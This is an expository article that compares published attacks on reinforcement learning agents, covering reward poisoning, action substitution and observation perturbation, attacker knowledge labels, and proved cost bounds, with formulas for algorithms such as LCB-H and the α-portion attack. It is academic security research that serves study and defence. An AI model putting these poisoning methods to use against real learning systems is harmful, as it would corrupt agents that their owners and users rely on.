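# Comparing attacks on reinforcement learning: what the attacker knows, what it wants and what it pays

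## Attacks on reinforcement learning and the properties used to compare them

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have applied it to robots, driving, recommender systems and financial trading. In an attack on reinforcement learning, somebody deliberately tampers with the agent's observations, actions or rewards, causing it to learn or do something its owner did not want.

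Researchers who propose a new attack often compare it with older ones in a table that has a row for each attack and a column for each property, such as what the attacker must know beforehand. Understanding each column requires a few basic ideas, which are easiest to explain with a small example.

### A chain of five states

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy world of five positions in a row. The agent can step left or right, but stepping left at the left-hand end leaves it where it is. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose that the agent starts at the left-hand end, that the move into the goal carries no penalty, and that each attempt, or episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal or has made ten moves.

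This description is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an environment in RL. An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards, and a transition model, which gives the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. In the chain these probabilities are all 0 or 1, but for a real robot they can fall in between because its wheels sometimes slip.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy in the chain is to go right every time. The value of a state under a policy, written V, is the total reward the agent can expect from there to the end of the episode. Under the best policy the position next to the goal has value 1, and the values fall to 0.9, 0.8 and finally 0.7 at the left-hand end. A Q-value is the same sum for an agent that first takes some particular action and only then follows the policy. At the left-hand end, "right" has a Q-value of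 0.7 and "left" has 0.6, because the bump wastes one move. In symbols, with H steps in an episode and reward r at each step:

$$V_h^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'}\,\Big|\,s_h=s,\pi\Big],\qquad Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'}\,\Big|\,s_h=s,\,a_h=a,\pi\Big]$$

Q-learning, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues attack, keeps a table of estimated Q-values and usually picks the action with the highest entry.

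Regret measures how much reward an agent loses while it learns. For each episode, take the value of the best policy, subtract the value of the policy the agent actually used, and add up the differences over all K episodes:

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_1^{*}(s_1^k)-V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1^k)\big]$$

An agent that bumps into the wall twice before heading right earns 0.5 instead of 0.7, so that episode adds 0.2 to its regret. If the agent never improves, its regret grows in proportion to the number of steps. A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, for example as the square root or the logarithm, so its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. This helps an attacker, because a learner that reliably finds the best policy will also reliably find whatever policy the attacker has made to look best. The theorems about attack cost discussed below assume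 a no-regret learner.

### Where an attacker can interfere

An agent and its environment interact in a loop. The agent observes the current state and picks an action, the environment carries out the action and returns a reward and a new state, and the agent, if it is still learning, updates its policy. An attacker can interfere with this loop in four places.

An attacker can change the agent's observation. In the chain, this would mean reporting a false position to the agent. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents that play Atari games this way, by changing the pixels of each frame. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changes of at most 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more in many cases. Converting the frame to an ordinary 8-bit image rounds away changes that small.

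An attacker can also change the action. The agent chooses "right", the attacker passes "left" to the environment, and the agent, unaware of the swap, attributes the resulting bump to "right". Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this as a class of attack on RL training. They acknowledged that it is weak in one respect, since the attacker cannot invent a reward or a state and can only use what the environment returns for one of its real actions.

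The attacker can also change the reward before it reaches the agent. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that learns from its users' reactions. The chatbot compliments a user, the user pretends to be angry, and the system records a negative reward.

Finally, the attacker can change the environment, meaning the transition model or the reward function. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, 2024) poisons both. In *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) consider the ability to change the environment often unrealistic or hard to obtain.

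The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies attacks differently. It groups observations and environment under "state", and its fourth category is for attacks that alter the structure or parameters of the agent's model. By its count, most attacks target the state and relatively few target rewards or actions.

The choice of channel limits what the attacker can achieve. Zhang and colleagues' attacker has a target policy, the behaviour it wants the learner to adopt, which in the chain example is to walk into the wall at the left-hand end. An attacker who controls rewards can bring this about by making the reward for each bump large enough. An attacker who controls only actions may be unable to. When the learner departs from the target policy, Liu and Lai's method replaces its action with one worse than the target action, so every state must have a worse action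 available. Nothing in the chain is worse than bumping into the wall for ten moves. Liu and Lai define the minimum gap as the smallest difference in value, over all states and steps, between following the target policy and taking the worst action. Here the minimum gap is zero, so their guarantee does not apply.

An attack's timing matters as much as its channel. A training-time attack, or poisoning, corrupts what a learner experiences, so that it learns a different policy. A test-time attack, or evasion, misleads a fixed policy without changing it. For example, an agent that learned to go right will do so again as soon as a test-time attack stops, but an agent that was poisoned into walking into a wall will keep doing so until someone retrains it.

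### Six attacks in one table

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, use a table to compare their attack with five earlier ones, all of which they class as attacks on actions. The table is typical of such comparisons.

Their own method, LCBT, searches a continuous range of actions for the most damaging substitute. LCB-H, by Liu and Lai (2021), estimates the worst action from what it observes and substitutes it when the learner doesn't choose the action the attacker wants. The d-portion attack, from Liu and Lai's *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), applies to settings where several agents learn at once. VA2C-P, by Sun and colleagues, identifies when in training bad data would change the learner's policy most.

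The other two attacks come from one research group. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) presents LAS, short for Look-ahead Action Space, which plans several moves ahead and spreads a fixed amount of disturbance over them. *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) presents a query-based attack that trains a second RL agent to push the first one off course.

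| Attack | Attacker's goal | Handles continuous actions? | Must know the MDP? | Must know the agent's model or algorithm? | Bound on attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCB-H | Agent learns a target policy | No | No | No | $O(H\,R(T)+SAH^4\log(SAT))$ |
| d-portion | Agent learns a target policy | No | Yes | No | $O(m^3R(T))$ |
| LAS | Lowest possible reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| VA2C-P | Target policy, or lowest possible reward | Yes | No | Yes | None |
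| Query-based | Agent reaches a target state (test-time) | Yes | No | No | None |
| LCBT | Agent learns a target policy | Yes | No | No | $O(R(T)+MH^3K^E\log(MT))$ |

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, K the number of episodes, and T = KH the total number of steps. R(T) bounds the learner's regret, m is the number of agents, M is the number of regions LCBT divides the states into, and E lies between 0 and 1.

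The goal column lists what the attacker wants. An attacker who forces a target policy wants the agent to behave in a specified way in every state, while one who wants low reward does not care how the agent fails. An attacker who steers the agent to a target state wants it to end up there by any route.

Continuous actions are chosen from a range, such as a steering angle, rather than from a short list such as left and right. LCB-H keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state, so it can handle five actions but can't handle the infinitely many in a range.

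The MDP column shows whether the attacker knows the rewards and the transition model in advance. An attacker who knows both can calculate the value of any policy, and therefore the worst action in any state, before the agent acts. Otherwise, the attacker has to estimate these from observed play or use a method that does not need them.

The column on the agent's model or algorithm uses one mark for two kinds of knowledge. The model is the trained network with its weights, and the algorithm is the procedure that produces and updates it. LAS and VA2C-P both get a "yes", but LAS needs the network to compute its disturbances, while VA2C-P can work without the weights if the attacker knows which learning algorithm the agent uses.

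Attack cost measures the attacker's effort, and a bound is a proved upper limit on it. For LCB-H and LCBT, the cost is the number of steps on which the attacker replaces the agent's action. If that number grows more slowly than the total number of steps, T, the attacker interferes on a shrinking share of steps while the learner settles into the target policy.

### What the table leaves unstated

Luo and colleagues mark the query-based attack as test-time. They do not mark LAS, but it is also a test-time attack, because Lee and colleagues assume an agent that has finished training and look for disturbances that ruin its performance. So four of the rows describe attacks that corrupt a learner, and two describe attacks on a trained policy. LAS and LCB-H cannot be compared on a common task, because LAS does not change what an agent learns and LCB-H works only while the agent is still learning.

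The d-portion row is the only one that concerns several agents. The full bound in Liu and Lai's 2023 paper is 2m³R(T) divided by the minimum gap, where m is the number of agents. With a single agent, whenever the agent does not choose the target action, the attacker substitutes either the target action or a bad one, each with probability one half. This is a special case of an attack that Liu and Lai analysed in 2021, and the two bounds agree exactly when m is 1. The factor of m³ therefore reflects the harder multi-agent problem rather than a weakness in the method.

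Three of the six rows have no cost bound, which does not indicate whether those attacks have a high or low cost. Their designers set a budget beforehand and ask how much damage the attacker can do within it. In LAS, the budget limits the total size of the disturbance over a window of steps. In VA2C-P, Sun and colleagues cap both the number of training rounds the attacker may poison and the amount of change in each. In the rows with a cost bound, the attacker commits to an outcome and the theorem limits the cost of achieving it.

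The bounds that do appear are abbreviated. All three leave out the minimum gap. With it restored, Liu and Lai's guarantee for LCB-H, which holds with probability at least 1 − 4p, reads:

$$\text{Cost}\le\frac{H\big(R(T)+2H^2\sqrt{\log(1/p)\,R(T)}\big)}{\Delta_{\min}}+\frac{307\,SAH^4\log(2SAT/p)}{\Delta_{\min}^2}$$

The last term grows a hundredfold when the gap shrinks tenfold, and its constants are large. Liu and Lai tested LCB-H in an environment with ten states and five actions, over a billion episodes of ten steps each, or ten billion steps in total. Average rewards ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so the minimum gap was at most 0.6. With these numbers, the last term alone exceeds twelve billion, which is more than the total number of steps the attacker could interfere with. In the experiment, the attack interfered with far fewer steps, and their number grew only with the logarithm of time. The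 bound is therefore informative about growth over very long runs, but it should not be read as an estimate of how many steps an attack would interfere with.

R(T) also means different things in different rows. In the LCB-H and LCBT bounds it is dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best policy for each episode. These attacks require this stricter standard than ordinary regret because the attacker's changing tactics make the environment appear to change. In the d-portion bound, R(T) is a multi-agent measure that compares each agent's results with those of the best single policy it could have played against the others.

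The most misleading entries are probably the two "no"s for the query-based attack. Its attacker does not need to read the victim's weights or write down a transition model, but Lee and colleagues assume in their 2020 paper that it has a working copy of, or a stand-in for, both the trained policy and the environment. They trained the attacking agent on these for five million steps. Luo and colleagues mention that the method requires permission to query the agent, but their table has no column for this. LAS also uses a copy of the environment, to simulate the next few moves, yet it gets a "yes" under knowledge of the MDP where the query-based attack gets a "no".

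The six attacks may not all manipulate the same thing. In LCB-H, LCBT and the d-portion attack, the environment receives the altered action and responds to it. In Sun and colleagues' attack, the environment carries out the agent's own actions. The attacker waits until the agent has finished a batch of them, then edits the record of states, actions or rewards before the learner updates from it.

### What "white-box" and "black-box" mean

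Many papers call an attacker white-box if it knows a great deal and black-box if it knows little, but authors disagree about what this knowledge is about.

In the introduction to Liu and Lai (2021), "white-box" can mean knowledge of the MDP, the agent's algorithm, its past policies, or all of these. In their analysis, however, the white-box attacker knows the environment's MDP but nothing about the learner. It doesn't need to, because the theorem covers any learner with sub-linear regret. Their black-box attacker knows neither the MDP nor the learner and observes only the states, actions and rewards.

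Sun and colleagues distinguish white-box from black-box attackers differently than Liu and Lai do, and the white-box attackers in the two papers may have no knowledge in common. None of Sun and colleagues' attackers knows the MDP. Their white-box attacker knows the learner's algorithm and, at each round, its current policy. Their black-box attacker also knows the algorithm but cannot see the policy, so it has to maintain a surrogate policy that imitates the learner's.

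The white-box attacker that Zhang and colleagues study knows the MDP and the Q-learning algorithm, and it reads the learner's table of Q-values at every step. The only things it doesn't know are the outcomes of future random events.

These differences lead to contradictory classifications. Luo and colleagues classify the 2023 multi-agent paper as white-box because the d-portion attacker needs the MDP. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in the comparison table of *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, classify it as black-box because the attacker has no access to the agents' policies, though they mark the environment as known. The 2023 paper also contains several attacks, some of which need no advance knowledge of the environment, so a single row can hardly describe it accurately. The paper itself uses three labels. The white-box attacker has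 full information about the environment. The gray-box attacker has none, but is given a target policy. The black-box attacker has to work out the target policy from a reward function that expresses its goal.

The term "black-box" covers attackers with very different amounts of knowledge and access. The better-informed of the two black-box attackers in Huang and colleagues' experiments has the training environment, the algorithm, its settings and the network's architecture, and lacks only the random numbers from which training began. It can therefore train a policy similar to the victim's and practise on that. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lets the attacker interact with the clean environment and build a substitute policy there. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the attacker starts with no information about the environment or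 the learner and gathers what it needs during the attack. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) has recordings of the task, which may come from another controller, and cannot test anything on the victim beforehand. Andam and colleagues restrict one of their attackers further, so that it can add disturbances to the agents' observations but cannot read them.

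| Source | Year | What a "white-box" attacker knows | What a "black-box" attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 2017 | The trained policy network | The training environment, and in one variant the algorithm, settings and architecture |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2020 | The MDP, the learning algorithm and the current Q-values | (no such attacker) |
| Sun and colleagues | 2020 | The learner's algorithm and policy, but not the MDP | The learner's algorithm, but neither its policy nor the MDP |
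| Liu and Lai | 2021 | The MDP | Only the states, actions and rewards it observes |
| Liu and Lai | 2023 | The full multi-agent environment | Only what it observes, plus its own reward function; no target policy |
| Luo and colleagues | 2024 | The MDP | Only the states, actions and rewards it observes |
| Andam and colleagues | 2025 | The learning algorithm and the policy's weights and architecture | Anything from the training environment down to nothing, but not the policy's weights or architecture |

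## Four views on which attacker a comparison should assume

The conflicting labels partly reflect a disagreement about what a comparison of attacks is for. A company testing its own agent before release wants to know how badly it could fail, while someone estimating the threat from outsiders wants to know what they could do in practice. Researchers have taken four positions on which attacker to assume, and some hold two at once. They often state these positions in an introduction or ethics statement without arguing for them in full.

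### Assume the best-informed attacker

Whoever tests an agent normally owns it and can read its policy network. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) use this fact in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* to argue for assuming a well-informed attacker. Their attack, PA-AD, disturbs a trained agent's observations and needs access to the agent's policy. They admit that this requirement restricts malicious attackers, but an owner can meet it, so they conclude that PA-AD is more useful to defenders. Yanchao Sun and Furong Huang, who co-wrote the paper, also designed VA2C-P.

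Having the agent's policy cannot weaken an attacker's best available attack, because the attacker can always ignore it. An attacker without the policy may be limited to weaker attacks, in which case the agent passes an easier test than it could have been given.

Sun and colleagues criticise ATLA, an earlier method for training robust agents, because its attacker treats the agent as a black box even though the trainer has access to the network. ATLA alternates between training the agent and training this attacker against it. In a simulation of a four-legged robot, one ATLA-trained agent scored 5,359 without an attack and 3,765 under a black-box attack. PA-AD, with the same limit on the size of its changes, cut the score to 220. Testing only with the black-box attack would have made the agent look fairly safe.

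Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021) write in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* that an all-knowing attacker is often unrealistic, but that assuming one is useful because it gives designers an upper limit on the damage to expect. A test will underestimate that limit if its attack is too weak. Sun and colleagues concede that an attacker trained by RL may never find the worst possible disturbance, so an agent that survives their test could still fail against a better attacker.

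Owning an agent also doesn't mean knowing everything about its environment. Demontis and colleagues note that traffic may be too complex for anyone to model explicitly, so even the maker of a driving agent may lack a transition model. PA-AD's attacker doesn't know the transition model either. The argument from ownership therefore justifies assuming that the attacker knows the policy, and the learning algorithm if the owner trained the agent. It justifies assuming knowledge of the whole MDP only if the owner also controls the environment, for example in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues make this assumption in their attack on Q-learning.

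### Assume the least-informed attacker

*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, by Amin Rakhsha, Xuezhou Zhang, Xiaojin Zhu and Adish Singla, starts from the person who would carry out an attack. Its example is a seller on a shopping site who posts fake purchases and reviews so that the site's ranking system promotes a product. The seller knows little about how the market responds or which ranking algorithm the site uses, and so can't use an attack that requires this knowledge. The threats anticipated in earlier papers therefore "might be pessimistic". Part of this criticism applies to the attack on Q-learning, which three of the four had also co-written.

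The proposed attacker, like the one in Liu and Lai's LCB-H, starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm. It assumes only that the learners are competent. It watches a series of learners take turns at the same task, as personal assistants might when each adapts to its own user. It sees their states, actions and rewards, and alters the rewards.

The paper's attack, U2, forces a target policy without full knowledge, at an attack cost not much above that of the best attack with full knowledge. This main result undercuts the paper's own premise, since it suggests that the earlier estimates were not very pessimistic, at least for this kind of reward poisoning.

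The seller is also a poor match for the attacker in the theorem, who sees every state each learner visits and can rewrite any reward. A seller posting fake reviews can probably do neither. An attacker who starts with no knowledge may still have far more access than a real attacker would.

An attacker that starts out knowing little about the agent can learn more, so keeping the network secret may only delay it. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, describe passive attacks, in which the attacker only watches the agent to infer how it works. They also recount an earlier experiment of theirs, in which the attacker knew the victim's reward function and trained a replica in the same environment. More than 70% of the disturbances that worked on one network also worked on the other. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* covers a later method by Chen and colleagues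 that identifies the training algorithm from the agent's sequences of actions, then trains an imitation of the agent.

### Rank attacks by proved cost

Rakhsha and his co-authors are also among the theorists who want guarantees. They acknowledge that VA2C-P performed strongly in experiments but point out that it targets one family of learning algorithms. A theorem can cover every learner that meets a stated condition, even in untested environments.

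The simplest bound in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, uses an attack cost averaged over all steps and all learners. The cost at each step is the size of any change the attacker makes to the reward, plus a penalty λ if the learner departs from the target policy.

Suppose the attacker knows the MDP. It can reduce the rewards for other actions until the target policy is the best one by a margin ε, and leave the rewards for the target actions alone. It then pays nothing while a learner follows the target policy. Each departure costs at most λ plus the largest reduction in any reward, written ‖Δ‖∞. A competent learner will make few departures, because each one now earns it less. With L learners taking T steps each, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

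$$\text{Cost}(T,L)\le\big(\lVert\Delta\rVert_\infty+\lambda\big)\cdot\frac{\text{SubOpt}(T,\varepsilon,\delta/L)}{T}$$

SubOpt is the largest number of steps on which a learner chooses an action that no policy within ε of the best would choose. For a no-regret learner, it grows more slowly than T. If it grew as the square root of T and the factor in front of the fraction were 2, the average cost would be at most 0.02 after ten thousand steps and 0.002 after a million. The proof assumes only that the learner's algorithm is competent.

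The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and the algorithms the paper names as competent enough, such as UCRL2 and UCBVI, come from work on small, tabular problems. The theorem does not cover an agent that steers a car from camera images. The paper also assumes that every policy visits every state with some positive probability. Even the chain of five states fails this condition, because an agent that always steps left never leaves the first position.

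Attacks with the same kind of theoretical guarantee can also differ in how much damage they do in practice. Sun and colleagues prove that a perfect solution to PA-AD's training problem gives the most damaging attack possible within the attacker's budget. The sealed-box attack, SA-RL, has the same kind of guarantee. Yet in MountainCar, a simple control task whose lowest possible score is −200, SA-RL reduced the agent's score to −128, while PA-AD reduced it to −199.45 after the same amount of training.

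### Describe access instead of ranking knowledge

Behzadan and Munir list the parts of a system that an attacker might reach, as an alternative to a single scale of knowledge. The list covers observations, actions, rewards and the environment, and adds the memory of past experience from which the agent learns. An attacker targeting a self-driving car could rearrange obstacles on the road or blind the cameras with a laser. If the reward depends on the distance to a destination, false GPS signals would corrupt it. The attacker could also break into the car's software and edit the stored experience.

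These attacks require very different knowledge and access. An attacker who points a laser from the roadside may know nothing about the network, while one who can edit the agent's memory has already got into the computer. A label such as "black-box" covers both the roadside attacker and an intruder who has reached the memory but not the weights.

Behzadan and Munir also divide knowledge into information about the agent and information about the environment, and ask how well the attacker can observe events as they happen. In the video game Pong, an attacker who knows how the game works and sees every move can predict what comes next and plan a series of disturbances, but one with the same knowledge who sees the agent's moves only now and then may be unable to plan. The budget can limit both how many pixels the attacker changes in a frame and how many frames it changes.

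Demontis and colleagues add an attacker that is hard to place on a scale of knowledge. This attacker, which they call gray-box, may learn everything about the system, but a few seconds late, when the situation has already changed. Against a moving car, its complete knowledge could be less useful than a rough guess made in time. They also discuss printed stickers that confuse an agent's vision, which an attacker can place in the scene without touching the sensors. In one experiment, such a sticker could stop an object-grasping system from doing its task.

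However, a detailed description doesn't identify the worst attack. A company with time to defend against only one attack needs some estimate of damage and likelihood to choose between defending against a laser and defending against an intruder. Behzadan and Munir also depart from the full description in their own summary table, which sorts early attacks by timing, by the part attacked, and by "whitebox" or "blackbox", but has no column for knowledge of the environment.

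### How three surveys sort the same attacks

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, classify attacks first by whether they alter what the agent observes or how the environment behaves, then by goal and by the method of computing the disturbance. They place attacks on actions under the environment's behaviour because, to the agent, the effects of its actions seem to have changed. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* puts attacks on actions in a separate class.

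Demontis and colleagues group attacks by the kind of security they violate. An attack that forces a target policy on the agent in every state violates availability, because the system no longer does its job. If the attack forces the policy only in certain states, it violates integrity, because the system otherwise works normally. An attacker who only wants low reward violates integrity at test time but availability during training.

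| Survey | Main way of sorting | Place of attacks on actions | What a "white-box" attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schott and colleagues | Altered part: observations or the environment's behaviour | The environment's behaviour | The agent's architecture, parameters and training data, possibly also the environment |
| *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Altered part: state, action, reward or the agent's model | A separate class | The model, without further detail |
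| Demontis and colleagues | Security violated: integrity, availability or privacy | Depends on the attacker's goal | Training data, observations, algorithm, policy, actions and reward |

Published classifications of LAS, an attack that spreads disturbances to an agent's actions over several steps, differ widely. Schott and colleagues, whose survey covers attacks on trained agents, list it as white-box because the attacker follows the gradient of the agent's own Q-value network to find a damaging action. The table in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists it as black-box and training-time. Schott and colleagues' entry fits the original paper. A reader who searched the other table for white-box attacks on trained agents would miss LAS.

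That table also marks LCBT as both a test-time and a training-time attack, although LCBT works by changing what a learner learns. These two entries look like errors rather than differences in definition.

In 2020 Huan Zhang and colleagues studied disturbances to observations in a framework called the state-adversarial MDP. Schott and colleagues classify this work as black-box, while *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* classifies it as white-box. This disagreement is easier to explain than some others, because each survey is right about part of the paper. According to Sun and colleagues, the paper includes an attack that compares the agent's policy before and after a disturbance, so the attacker needs access to the policy. The paper also shows that finding the best disturbance is itself an RL problem, which an attacker can solve without seeing inside the agent.

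An attack can be white-box at one stage and black-box at another. Schott and colleagues describe a method called ATN, which trains a second network to produce the disturbances. They classify the training as white-box because it requires gradients from the victim, but the attack itself as black-box because the trained network runs without any access to the victim's internals.

Much of the literature would need different labels under the definitions used by Demontis and colleagues. They reserve "black-box" for an attacker who knows nothing about the system, and they count observations, actions and rewards as knowledge. The attackers in LCB-H and U2 see all three during the attack, so by this standard they are gray-box. Demontis and colleagues also leave the transition model out of their list of what a white-box attacker knows, although knowing that model is what makes Liu and Lai's attacker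 white-box.

### Questions that could settle the disagreement

Better definitions would remove some of these conflicts, but the four views also rest on different guesses about how much knowing the environment helps an attacker. If it helps little, results for an attacker who knows the MDP are also a reasonable guide to what outsiders can do, and the objection that those results are too pessimistic is much weaker. If it helps a great deal, keeping the environment's details secret is a real defence.

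The bound above assumes only that the learner is competent, but an attacker who knows the learner's algorithm and watches it update might reach the same goal sooner or with less tampering. Owners testing trained agents most need to know how much gradients help an attacker. If attacks that use gradients do no more damage than attacks that only query the network, the owner's access to the network's internals adds little to the test.

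Ranking attacks by cost also requires a common scale for goals and costs, and Schott and colleagues see difficulties with this even among attacks that all alter the environment's behaviour. Ideally, researchers would measure how far an attack moves the next state from where it would otherwise have been. Most simulators cannot easily replay a step without the attack, so researchers usually measure the size of the change they made instead. However, a small change to a car's steering angle and a small change to a nearby vehicle's position have no common unit.

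## Whether the attacker must know the environment

Several attacks that force a learner to adopt a target policy come in two versions, one for an attacker who knows the MDP and one for an attacker who doesn't. Comparing their guarantees shows roughly how much this knowledge helps. It usually reduces the amount of manipulation an attack needs, but it seldom determines whether the attack can succeed.

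### Changing rewards or transitions with full knowledge

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker that knows every reward and transition probability but not the learner's algorithm. The attacker designs a poisoned MDP in which the target policy beats every other policy by at least a margin ε. It then feeds the learner rewards or next states from this MDP instead of the real ones, so a competent learner settles on the target policy.

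Comparing the target policy with every alternative would take too long in all but tiny environments. For example, with 100 states and two actions there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to check the target policy's neighbours, which differ from it in a single state. There are 100 of them in this example.

Suppose a neighbour takes action a in state s and otherwise follows the target policy. An attacker who leaves the rewards for target actions alone must lower the reward for a in s by

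$$\Delta(s,a)=\left[\frac{\rho^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}-\rho^{\pi_\dagger}+\varepsilon}{\mu^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)}\right]^{+}$$

Here ρ is a policy's average reward per step, π† is the target policy, π†{s;a} is the neighbour, and μ is the share of time the neighbour spends in s. The numerator is the neighbour's average reward minus the target policy's, plus the margin. If the result is negative, the attacker changes nothing. The cut has to be larger in a state the neighbour rarely visits, because it takes effect only when the neighbour is there.

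This reward attack always has a solution if every policy keeps visiting every state. Changing the transitions is harder and sometimes impossible. If all rewards are equal, every policy earns the same amount whatever the transitions are, so the attacker cannot make the target policy earn more than the others. When the attack is possible, the attacker can send the learner towards the least valuable state whenever it takes a non-target action. Rakhsha and colleagues tested both attacks on a chain of four states, with a target policy of always going right. The reward attack worked for every margin they tried, but the transition attack became impossible once the margin exceeded 0.85.

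The attacker could also make the target actions more attractive by raising their rewards. For an attacker who alters the environment once, before an agent plans its policy, this can require a much smaller change than altering only the other actions. Against a learner, however, an attacker that adds 0.2 to the reward for a target action must do so each time the learner takes that action. A successfully poisoned learner takes target actions almost all the time, so the total change to its rewards grows in proportion to the number of steps.

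Leaving target actions untouched avoids this, because the attacker then intervenes only when the learner takes a non-target action, which a no-regret learner does on a shrinking share of steps. In the four-state tests against UCRL, a no-regret algorithm, the average manipulation per step fell toward zero when attacks were limited to non-target actions, while the total manipulation in unrestricted attacks kept rising at a constant rate.

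### Replacing actions with full knowledge

The same reasoning applies to attackers who replace actions. Suppose every episode lasts one step and the learner has three actions, with mean rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The attacker wants the learner to choose the action with mean reward 0.5.

Liu and Lai first consider an exchange attack, which sends the environment the target action when the learner picks the best action, and the best action when the learner picks the target. The learner sees a reward of about 0.9 for the target action and about 0.5 for the best one, so it settles on the target. But the attacker must then intervene every time the learner chooses the target. If the learner chooses other actions 500 times in 10,000 steps, the attacker makes at least 9,500 swaps. The attack also doesn't reduce the learner's reward, because the environment keeps receiving the best action.

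Their α-portion attack never interferes with the target action. When the learner picks anything else, the attacker executes the worst available action with probability α and the target action with probability 1 − α. "Worst" means the action with the lowest Q-value if the agent follows the target policy from the next step on. To the learner, every non-target action a in state s now appears to be worth

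$$\overline{Q}_h(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,V_h^{\dagger}(s)+\alpha\min_{a'}Q_h^{\dagger}(s,a')$$

where V† and Q† are values under the target policy. The target action itself is still worth V†, so it leads by α times the difference between V† and the lowest Q†. This difference is never smaller than the minimum gap, Δmin. The proof works backwards from the last step of an episode. Nothing follows that step, so the target action is clearly best there, and once the target policy is best from step h + 1 onwards, the same calculation makes it best at step h.

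Each departure from the target policy therefore adds at least αΔmin to the learner's expected regret. If the total regret is at most R(T), the expected number of departures times αΔmin cannot exceed R(T). Dividing gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Cost}]\le\mathbb{E}[\text{departures}]\le\frac{R(T)}{\alpha\,\Delta_{\min}}$$

The cost can be lower than the number of departures because the attacker sometimes draws the same action that the learner chose.

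An attacker who knows the MDP can set α to 1. In the example, it replaces both non-target actions with the one worth 0.1. The learner sees rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, so the target action is better by 0.4. A learner whose total regret is 200 can choose non-target actions at most 200/0.4 = 500 times on average. With α at one half, the gap would be 0.2 and the limit would be 1,000.

An attacker who changes rewards could create the same lead of 0.4 by lowering the reward of 0.9 to 0.1. The learner would again stray at most 500 times, so the total change in reward would be at most 0.8 × 500 = 400. Lowering the reward only to 0.4 would be less conspicuous each time, but the lead would shrink to 0.1. The learner could then stray up to 2,000 times, so these smaller changes could add up to a larger total, as much as 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000.

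### Finding the worst action by trial and error

An attacker that did not know the MDP would not know which action in this example gives a reward of 0.1. LCB-H has to find the worst action in every state from the interactions it observes.

To find the worst action, the attacker needs Q-values under the target policy, but early in training the learner rarely follows that policy, so its rewards estimate those values poorly. LCB-H corrects for this with importance sampling, which reweights data collected under one policy to estimate the value of another. When the learner picks a non-target action, the attacker replaces it with the target action with probability 1 − 1/H and with its current candidate for the worst action with probability 1/H, where H is the episode length.

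To estimate an action's value, the attacker adds the action's immediate reward to the weighted reward from the rest of the episode. The weight is zero if the attacker executed a candidate on any later step, because the episode then stopped following the target policy. Otherwise, the weight is multiplied by H/(H − 1) for each later step on which the attacker substituted the target action, to make up for the episodes given zero weight. Later steps on which the learner chose the target action itself don't change the weight.

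Liu and Lai keep the weight small here by setting α, the share of departures on which the attacker executes a candidate, to 1/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With ten steps, the weight can reach at most (10/9)⁹, or about 2.6. If α were 1/2, the weight could reach 2⁹ = 512, and a few unusual episodes could ruin the estimate.

The candidate is the action with the lowest value of

$$L_h(s,a)=\hat{Q}_h^{\dagger}(s,a)-\big(e(H-h)+1\big)\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2SAT/p)}{N_h(s,a)}}$$

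This is a lower confidence bound, the lowest value still plausible given the data. Q̂† is the estimate, N is the number of times the environment has received action a in state s at step h, and p is the accepted probability of error. An action the attacker has rarely tried has a very low bound, so the attacker tries it. With more observations, the bound rises towards the action's true value, and the attacker switches to a worse action if this one turns out to be tolerable.

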